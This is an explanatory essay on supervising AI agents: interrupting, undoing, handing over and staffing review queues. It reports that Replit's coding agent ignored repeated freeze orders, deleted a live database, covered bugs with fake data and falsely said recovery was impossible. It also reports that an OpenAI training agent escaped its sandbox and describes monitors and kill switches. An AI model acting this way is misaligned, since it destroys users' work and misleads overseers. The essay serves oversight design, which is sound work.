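One well-known incident involved a mistaken assumption, an ignored instruction and a false report. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor at SaaStr Fund, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language and let the agent write the code, a practice called vibe coding. After more than 100 hours, the agent deleted the app's live database.

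TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to July 17, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He discovered the deletion the next day. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the user's account of what followed. Combined with Replit's statements and press reports, it allows a fairly full reconstruction:

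| Step | What Lemkin assumed | What the agent did or reported | How Replit's product worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the app | Test data and live data were separate | Worked with direct access to live data | One database served previews, testing and live use |
| Freezing the code | Written orders could stop all changes | Kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capitals | No setting could enforce a freeze |
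| Deletion | The live records were safe | Ran destructive commands after some queries returned no data | Nothing separated the agent from the live records |
| Recovery | The data might be gone for good | Reported that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible | A rollback could restore the database |

The agent erased records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin then tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes this as a manual recovery, but in both accounts the agent was wrong.

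The false report about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was still available. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, already explained that a rollback included database changes, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on July 20 that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs."

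The missing documentation explains why the agent lacked the answer, but not why it confidently gave a wrong one. It could have said it didn't know and suggested asking Replit. Lemkin called it lying. Fortune reports that he thought the agent had either made up its response or been unaware of the recovery options, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

The agent's confession is even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent confirmed this and later said it had "panicked instead of thinking." The question already contained the accusation, and language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked. The missing records prove the deletion, but not that the agent panicked.

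In a public statement, Masad confirmed that the agent deleted live data and called this unacceptable. The statement doesn't cover every detail of Lemkin's account, such as the number of warnings or the fake reports of the previous day, and Replit hasn't published a log of the session. Lemkin also had some warning. By his account, he had told the agent eleven times in capitals to stop changing code, which was good evidence that telling it didn't work.

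Replit responded by separating the databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company planned to extend this to all users within weeks, with no action needed from them. Separating the databases was sensible because it made the system match what Lemkin had assumed. The alternative was to explain the shared database to every new customer and hope they remembered it. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation, improved the restore function and began work on a mode for planning without changing any code. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

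### Does awareness have to be shared?

Researchers disagree about what went wrong in cases like this because they disagree about what a team needs to know. Endsley holds that people working together need to perceive, understand and foresee the same things wherever their tasks overlap. On this account, Lemkin and the agent both needed to have the same information about whether the database was live, because it affected both their tasks. The remedy would be to show it to both, for example with a permanent label on the screen and in the agent's instructions.

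Neville Stanton, a human-factors researcher at the University of Southampton, and his colleagues instead treat situation awareness as distributed across a whole system, including its documents, displays and software. The people in it hold different information and use it for different purposes. Their pieces of information must be compatible, and each must reach whoever needs it in time. From this point of view, the problem was that the recovery instructions were in a manual and never appeared in the conversation where Lemkin needed them. He didn't have to understand how Replit stored data.

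Part of the dispute is about whether software or a manual can be aware of anything. In the ordinary sense a manual can't, and calling the Replit system "aware" of the rollback would have done little to help Lemkin. But the distributed view doesn't require that claim. It can be used to trace where information is, who needs it and whether it reaches them.

The two views lead to different designs for the invented invoice agent. Following Endsley, the company would make sure that the supervisor and the agent both know each supplier's valid bank account. Following Stanton, it could keep the verified account in the payment system, which would reject payments to any other account, so neither the supervisor nor the agent would need to remember it. The second design is better for ordinary payments because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can fail when pieces of information conflict.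 If the verified account has closed and a genuine letter announces a new one, someone has to connect the two facts, and spreading the information around doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

Endsley's and Stanton's theories differ less than they seem to. Endsley requires the two sides to agree only on what both need to know, and Stanton doesn't deny that some tasks require people to know the same thing. For most business systems, it seems reasonable to share a short list of facts, such as the goal, the limits and the open disputes, and keep the rest in other systems.

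In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a March commentary, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise a difficulty for the shared list as well. They keep Endsley's three levels but question the assumption that a team can maintain agreement through regular updates. That assumption works when tasks and teammates are fairly stable, but an agent can revise its plan several times in an afternoon, and an early step may commit it to a course that nobody discussed.

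The agent can also change. Its developer may release a new model, the IT department may connect another tool, or stored notes from earlier work may alter which information it retrieves. Suppose the supervisor and the agent agree in March that "small" means under £50. In April, an update changes how the agent weighs its note of this agreement against the supplier's payment terms, and it starts to accept £80, although nobody has changed the agreement.

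Lou and colleagues go further, arguing that repeated exchanges can widen the gap in understanding. They offer no measurements, but a survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. In it, 15 of the 17 people asked had experienced an agent giving in to the user despite contrary evidence. If the hypothetical supervisor is wrong about a delivery and the agent keeps agreeing, each conversation could make the supervisor more confident in the mistaken belief.

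Human colleagues have always had to tell each other when their plans change. An agent could also announce any revision that affects the agreed goal, limits or outcome. This helps less with model updates than with changes of plan, because the agent may have no information that its behavior has changed. The company has to test for those changes.

Lou and colleagues propose measuring "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an agent expect the same future and give competing goals similar weight. The invented company could use a simple version in which, each evening, the supervisor and the agent separately predict what the agent will do with the next day's ten unusual invoices. If they agree on nine one week and on six the week after an update, the supervisor should look at the four differences before the agent pays anything.

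## Interrupting an agent, undoing its actions and taking over

If a supervisor spots a problem before an agent starts, they only need to hold the work back. Once the agent has started, they have to interrupt it. Stopping the agent is often easier than finding out what it has finished, undoing what it shouldn't have done and continuing the work from there.

### Four ways to step in

A supervisor can pause an agent, redirect it, stop it or reverse what it has done. Each control needs different support from the software:

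| Control | Effect | What the software must support |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The agent keeps its place and can continue later | Safe stopping points; a saved record of finished and unfinished steps |
| Redirecting | The agent continues with a changed goal or limit | New instructions between steps, which also apply to actions already waiting |
| Stopping | The agent does no more work on the task | A switch outside the agent; withdrawal of its credentials |
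| Reversing | The company cancels or offsets the agent's actions | Staged changes, backups or compensating transactions |

Suppose the invoice agent is making 60 payments. For each invoice, it submits the payment to the bank, waits for confirmation, marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger and emails the supplier. The supervisor notices something odd and stops the agent immediately. At that point, the agent has just submitted the 38th payment, £5,150 to the packaging supplier, but hasn't recorded it.

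| Invoices in the invented run | At the bank | In the ledger | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Paid | Paid | Nothing, if the payments were right |
| 1 (packaging, £5,150) | Paid | Unpaid | Record the payment |
| 22 | No payment | Unpaid | Pay later |

If a clerk now tells the agent to pay every invoice that the ledger shows as unpaid, the packaging supplier receives £10,300. Marking each invoice as paid before submitting the payment wouldn't solve this, because a badly timed stop would then leave a supplier unpaid while the ledger showed the invoice as paid. Software can group changes within one database so that either all of them take effect or none do, but the company can't normally do this across the ledger and the bank, because they are separate systems.

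A pause should therefore take effect at a safe stopping point, a moment when the systems agree. In the invented run, that moment comes after the agent has emailed one supplier and before it submits the next payment. If each invoice takes 20 seconds, the supervisor waits 20 seconds at most. The agent could instead send all 60 payments to the bank in one file, which would leave fewer moments when the systems disagree, but the supervisor could not then step in between the first payment and the last.

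A power cut or crash can interrupt the agent before it reaches a safe stopping point, so the agent also needs to record each payment, with a unique reference, before submitting it. After an interruption, the agent or a clerk can look up the last reference at the bank to see whether that payment went through. The agent should also reread its orders before it continues, in case any changed during the pause.

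Redirecting an agent can leave records that are accurate but inconsistent. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent, halfway through the run, to stop paying delivery charges that aren't on the order. The agent has already paid such charges to some suppliers and now refuses to pay them to others. Someone has to decide whether to reclaim the earlier payments, which is easier if the software records which instruction applied to each one. Payments waiting in a queue are easy to overlook, because the agent prepared them under the old rule and may never check them again.

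One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues restarted the agent with a better prompt. This works for unreleased code because the developer can throw away the first attempt. But restarting a payment run from the beginning would pay 38 suppliers twice, unless the payment system rejected the duplicates.

An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had ignored repeated orders to change nothing. Withdrawing the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that let it into other systems) is more reliable. The company also has to withdraw the keys of any subagents that have their own, and find out how long a withdrawn key keeps working, because some systems accept a key until it expires.

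The order in which a company withdraws an agent's access also matters. If the company in our invented example cuts off the bank and the ledger together, the agent can't record a payment it has just made. Cutting off the bank first and the ledger a minute later gives the agent time to finish its records. But if a fraudster may have hijacked the agent with planted instructions, the company should cut off everything at once and repair the records by hand, since the agent might falsify them if it still had access to the ledger.

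### Cancelling, restoring and compensating

Suppose the supervisor stopped the invented run because 3 of the 37 completed payments went to new bank accounts that nobody had confirmed. If the company stages its payments by holding them in a queue until 5 p.m., the supervisor can cancel those three and let the other 34 go. This is the easiest kind of reversal because nothing has happened outside the company yet, but staging delays every payment by a few hours.

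Without a queue, the bank has already sent the money. Restoring the ledger from that morning's backup would make things worse, because it would erase the records of the 34 correct payments and anything the clerks had entered since the backup, while the bank would still have paid all 38. A backup works best when the damage is confined to the data it covers, as in the Replit case, where a rollback recovered the records.

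The remaining option is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. For example, a company can ask a supplier to return an overpayment or deduct it from the next invoice. Both the mistake and the correction stay in the books, which is useful to an auditor. But the correction depends on other people's cooperation, and a fraudster won't send the money back. The order of corrections also matters. If the company sends a replacement payment before it corrects the account number in the supplier record, the second payment goes to the same wrong account.

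### What Anthropic found about interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people step in. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other software use its models.

The study measures work in turns, each of which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the growth came partly from users trusting the agent with longer jobs, and not only from better models.

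People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

Anthropic also had Claude, its own model, work out the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

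| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
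| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 19 percent of the interruptions therefore happened because the person had what they needed, wanted to do the next part themselves, or had changed their mind, and not because the agent had made a mistake.

On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

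### Are experienced users watching?

Anthropic attributes the two trends to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it actively and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action.

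The same figures could also arise without closer monitoring. Someone who objects to an action can refuse it at an approval prompt. With automatic approval there is no prompt, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Switching to automatic approval could therefore raise the interruption rate even if people objected no more often than before.

Experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same approval mode. Suppose instead that experience changed only how often people chose automatic approval, and that the interruption rate in each mode stayed fixed. Assume also that every session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as automatic approval rose from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns in automatic sessions and 1 percent in the others, which seems unlikely.

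Experienced users may interrupt more often because their tasks are harder, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also have been quicker to interrupt from the start. The trends cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and people who use an agent that much may differ from other users.

People's reasons for interrupting an agent only partly support Anthropic's reading. Supplying a technical correction requires some understanding of what the agent is doing, but a person can notice that it is slow or stuck just from how long it is taking.

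A bigger problem is that the interruption rate counts only the times people stepped in. A user who interrupts 9 percent of turns might be catching nearly every serious mistake or hardly any. Anthropic's later test of approval prompts planted dangerous commands to measure how often people caught them, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on people who watch an agent and can interrupt it. Until someone does, the February figures are good evidence that experienced users haven't left their agents unattended, but only weak evidence that they supervise them well.

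The figures may also not apply to other work. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release. The study also predates the switch to auto mode, which means beginners no longer start with manual approval.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls made through its API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. That last share was 87 percent for the simplest goals and 67 percent for complex ones. A model made these judgements from the context of each call, and Anthropic found that it tended to label calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably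 lower.

The 0.8 percent is an average, and the share of irreversible actions can be much higher in a particular job. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times before it does anything permanent. Suppose the invented invoice agent handles 200 invoices a week and takes 12 actions on each, for a total of 2,400. At Anthropic's average rate, about 19 of those actions would be irreversible. But if the company has no queue, 200 of the 2,400 are payments that it may be unable to recall, which is more than 8 percent.

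Counting actions also ignores their size, so a company should list its agent's irreversible actions by name and estimate the largest loss from each.

### Taking over after only watching

A supervisor who can stop an agent at any moment may not be ready to do its work. Bainbridge argued this about process plants in 1983, and Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a version of the argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, people had to make the decisions themselves.

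Endsley and Kiris found that people who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and that the delays were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Because the study measured awareness as well as performance, its result partly counters the objection that "lost awareness" is just another name for having made a mistake.

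They considered several possible causes. People who only monitor may become complacent and less vigilant, they may receive different feedback from the system, and they process information passively instead of actively. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. For example, someone watching a program choose a route can follow every turn without working out how the roads connect, which they would have to do to choose the route themselves.

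People may also stop watching without meaning to. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link this lapse to the mind's tendency to drift away from the task. When the automation then fails, operators may struggle to find the source of the fault and choose the right response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of people supervising an automated task.

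If passive processing is the main cause, a more detailed display alone will help little, and the supervisor needs some decisions to make. Researchers once treated each task as either the person's or the machine's. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later interest in intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved while the machine does part of the work.

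The invented company could give its supervisor ten ordinary invoices a week to decide without seeing the agent's answers. At six minutes each, this would take an hour and keep the supervisor in practice. Any disagreement with the agent would be worth investigating. The experiment involved a navigation task and an abrupt failure, so its results can't establish how much practice accounts work requires.

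### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of an automated trading system and took about 45 minutes to stop it. The system was a fixed program with no language model, but few cases show as clearly how an attempt to undo a change can go wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

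Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program that opened on August 1. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

The eighth server, missed in the update, still held code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code. When marked orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders even after the original ones were complete.

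Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account. But their screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In Endsley's terms, staff perceived the problem but didn't comprehend it. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

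Knight had no procedure for shutting down the router when it misbehaved, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a sudden fault, but here it meant that the old Power Peg code on those servers received the marked orders, and all seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

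The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. Switching off the router didn't remove these positions, which eventually cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

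Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, though better awareness might have helped them. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. It also found that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and hadn't linked the account's limit to anything that could stop trading.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix this. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated price quotes from test data. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

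For the invented invoice company, the equivalent control is a program that compares the bank's payments with the list of approved invoices and pauses the run if there are more payments than invoices. Anyone restoring an earlier version of the agent or its rules should also check first that it can handle today's data. An old version that misreads a newer invoice format could pay the wrong amounts.

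### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection intended to limit the harm if any one of them fails. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for stopping its models, also called Control Room, halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room halts a job by refusing it permission to use a model, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number and sends it with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before answering. Once a person or monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room refuses all its further requests. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all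 requests, so the work stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

This design doesn't depend on the job's code, which researchers change often, or on the model stopping when told to. It covers OpenAI's research systems, so a business that buys an agent still needs its own switch.

The halt stops only new output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running without the model. If a similar switch cut off the hypothetical invoice agent, a script it had already started could keep submitting payments. The bank would still process payments it had already accepted, and the supplier records would keep any changes the agent had made. An agent that submitted a payment every two seconds could also send another 17 before the halt took effect.

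Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents in training found a gap in its isolated environment and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI saying this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room could have shortened the last step, but the 35 seconds it takes to stop a run is less than half a percent of that delay.

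OpenAI had already described a rule meant to settle such doubts. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that when an alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule covered the September run, staff didn't follow it. The rule is sensible because it stops the activity when nobody can decide, whereas Knight's router kept trading in the same situation.

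The invented company could adopt a version of it in which a payment run pauses at the next safe stopping point if nobody has explained an alert about the run within 30 minutes. False alarms would delay some payments by a few hours, which most suppliers would hardly notice.

### When the agent hands over the work

Some takeovers are planned. Meta has tested a "human concierge" for its personal agent Muse, which phones American businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes. When Muse couldn't complete a call, it could hand the request to a trained contractor, who phoned instead. One employee had complained that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognized an automated caller. Meta turned the feature on for half of its employees. Shivam describes the test in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, summarizing a September 2026 Reuters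 report based on internal company posts.

A Meta vice-president reported that human callers in tests succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time, more often than Muse did alone. Part of that advantage is not due to skill, because a business that hangs up on software may talk to a person.

One employee wrote that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Another reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call to an internet provider. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to help the company build in privacy and safety protections. The spokesperson said Meta would release the feature to the public only when it was ready and with proper disclosures.

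Google used people in a similar way for Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants to make reservations. In 2019, about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15 percent of the rest. By those figures, a person took part in about 36 percent of all calls. Customers who think they are dealing only with software may share things they wouldn't tell a stranger, so they should know that people may also be involved.

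A handoff has to include enough information for the person to continue, and as little else as possible. Suppose the invented invoice agent has tried to phone the packaging supplier about its new bank account and can't get past a recorded menu. It passes the call to a clerk with this information:

| What the clerk needs | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| The task | Find out whether the supplier has changed banks |
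| How to do it safely | Call the number already on file, not the one on the invoice |
| What the agent has tried | Two calls on Tuesday, both cut off at the menu |
| What it has told the supplier | By email, that payment should arrive on Friday |
| The clerk's authority | May confirm the account; may not agree to new charges |
| The deadline | Thursday at 5 p.m., or the payment will be late |
| What the agent will do meanwhile | Hold this payment and leave the supplier record alone |

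The clerk doesn't need the agent's mailbox, the company's bank balance or other suppliers' invoices. If the software passed along the agent's whole trace, the clerk would receive much of that and have to search through it for the phone number. A short summary with access to selected records protects privacy and saves the clerk time.

Someone also has to accept the case. The agents in Electric Elves caused trouble when they passed decisions to people who didn't reply, and a clerk on leave can't make a call by Thursday. The agent should keep track of the deadline until a named person has taken over, and pass the case to someone else if nobody does. Once a clerk accepts the case, only that clerk should be able to act on it. Otherwise, the agent might release the payment while the clerk is still on the phone.

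The case usually goes back to the agent afterwards. If the clerk learned or agreed to something during the call, such as the supplier accepting payment a week late, the clerk has to record it where the agent will find it.

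## Supervising many agents at once

Taking over one case from one agent is manageable if the handoff is good. A supervisor of several agents gets such cases from all of them, at unpredictable times, and has no extra time to handle them. The supervisor's attention therefore limits how many agents one person can supervise, and a company can roughly estimate that number.

### How many agents one person can handle

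Researchers first encountered this problem with robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimated how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they call fan-out. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person then needs to get it going again.

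fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = 1 + neglect time / interaction effort

Suppose an agent can work alone for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 1 + 25/5, or 6. Six agents at 5 minutes each fill the half hour, so the supervisor has no time for other work.

Olsen and Goodrich expected the real number to be lower. A person with more robots has more to remember about each one, so the interaction effort grows. If every additional agent in the invented case adds a minute to the attention each one needs, four agents need 8 minutes each, and the formula gives 1 + 25/8, or about 4. Robots can also get in each other's way or run out of useful work. Olsen and Wood later worked on measuring the limit in their paper *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users gained little beyond about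 eight simulated robots. Olsen and Wood thought this figure depended heavily on the task.

Making agents more independent doesn't always let one person supervise more of them. If more detailed instructions let the hypothetical agent work alone for 55 minutes but take 15 minutes to write, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.7. Neglect time is also easy to overestimate, because an agent can look productive when it isn't. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an invoice agent might keep searching for an order that doesn't exist.

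Developers who run several coding agents mostly stay below six. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at their own research organization for *ParallelPilot*, and 8 of them usually ran three sessions at once. The most each user had ever run was typically between three and eight, though one had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra work. Sometimes an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question the user hadn't noticed, and one user could no longer remember what they had told the agent in another window.

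Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for a person. In an experiment with 16 developers, the dashboard raised the rate of completed tickets by 63 percent, and the peak number of agents each person supervised rose by one on average. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more able to redirect an agent. The tasks were short, but the result suggests that a display can help a person keep more agents busy without making that person better at judging the agents' work.

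### Escalations as a queue

The fan-out formula works as if agents took turns. In practice they ask for help at irregular times, so some questions wait even when the supervisor has enough time on average.

Suppose one reviewer at the invented company clears an average of 12 escalations an hour. If escalations arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the average time from arrival to resolution is 1/(12 − λ) hours.

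| Escalations per hour (invented) | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to resolution | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |

When 12 cases arrive an hour, the delay keeps growing. A manager who sees that a reviewer has 8 percent of the day free might conclude that there is room for another agent, even though the average case already takes an hour to clear.

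The table also shows that an escalation delays other cases. When escalations rise from 10 to 11 an hour, the average number of open cases rises from 5 to 11. Cases therefore accumulate six more hours of waiting and handling every hour. Only one of those hours belongs to the added escalation, and the other five are delays to other cases. An agent that considers only its own delay when deciding whether to escalate will escalate too often when the reviewer is busy.

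These figures assume that escalations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer takes them in order without tiring or going to lunch. They also assume a particular mix of handling times, with many short cases and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case:

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *s*

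Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *s* is the average handling time. The variability, *v*, is the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their average. It equals 1 in the table, so at 10 escalations an hour the wait is 5 × 1 × 5, or 25 minutes, and handling the case adds 5 more. The wait would be 12.5 minutes if every case took exactly 5 minutes, and 62.5 minutes if the standard deviation of the handling times were 10 minutes.

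An agent can reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the queue if it makes handling times more variable. Suppose staff at the hypothetical company handle 8 cases an hour by hand, at exactly 6 minutes each. With an agent they need only 2 minutes to review a case, but 5 percent of cases contain an error that they miss and that takes another hour to repair. The average handling time falls from 6 minutes to 5, but the average wait rises from 12 minutes to 39, because everyone else waits while somebody repairs the bad case. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. A company that reports only average handling time would see the improvement but not the longer wait.

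Correlated failures violate the assumptions most severely. Suppose the hypothetical bank changes its payment format one morning and 24 payments fail together. That is two hours of work for a reviewer who clears 12 an hour, but because ordinary escalations keep arriving at 10 an hour, the backlog takes about 12 working hours to clear. Adding agents makes such a failure worse if they all depend on the same bank connection or the same model.

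Adding a second reviewer doubles capacity, but at 11 escalations an hour it cuts the average time per case from 60 minutes to about 6, because at least one reviewer is usually free when a case arrives. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, applies the version of the formula for several reviewers and concludes that a company can't choose its escalation rule separately from its staffing. It also requires that an action be refused by default if nobody can review it in time. For most payments, the refusal would lead to a late fee at worst.

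If the agents' output keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, no arrangement of the queue will let people review everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that the share of work reviewed must then fall toward zero. If the invented company has just enough reviewers to check everything today and its volume grows by 5 percent a month, they will be able to review 56 percent of the work after a year and 31 percent after two.

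Reviewers may also check less carefully when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo use a mathematical model to show that this can be rational, because time spent on one case delays the rest. In the model, a reviewer short of time lets more low-risk and medium-risk work through unread. The model doesn't measure how much real reviewers do this.

### What the work does to people

Surveys in 2026 found that agents reduce people's workload but leave them with demanding supervision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 percent of the 203 developers surveyed said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was one of the hardest, with 58 percent giving it that rating, close to the 59 percent for understanding and reviewing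 code they hadn't written. Bainbridge's argument predicts this combination of reduced workload and demanding supervision.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes review backlogs. Developers reported larger and more numerous code changes, and the people submitting them sometimes couldn't explain what they were for. They said the heavier load led to fatigue, then to shallow or missed reviews, and later to code that was harder to maintain. One team had several interdependent changes open at once, so nobody could tell what accepting one would do. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, while 19 percent disagreed. These are developers' accounts, and nobody counted the defects that tired reviewers missed.

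Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers and named the mental fatigue linked to AI use "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI had experienced it, and that people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who summarizes the researchers' article, continuous monitoring was the most taxing use of AI. Productivity rose as people used up to three tools at once, then fell when they used more.

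The limit of three tools resembles the three sessions that developers usually run, but tools and agents are different. The survey also relied on self-reports of whether people had ever felt such fatigue, so it can't show how often they feel it. Supervising agents can't be the whole explanation, because ITPro reports a rate of 26 percent in marketing and 18 percent in software development, where agents are much more common. The survey is a reason to limit how many agents one person oversees, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

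A company can find out how much work its own reviewers can handle by measuring them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. It suggests tracking how long cases wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

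Planted errors are the most useful of these measures if the company tests reviewers both with plenty of time and under their normal workload. Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors in the first test and 8 in the second. The reviewer evidently has the necessary knowledge, so more training would help little, while a lighter workload might double the catch rate.

### Choosing what to review

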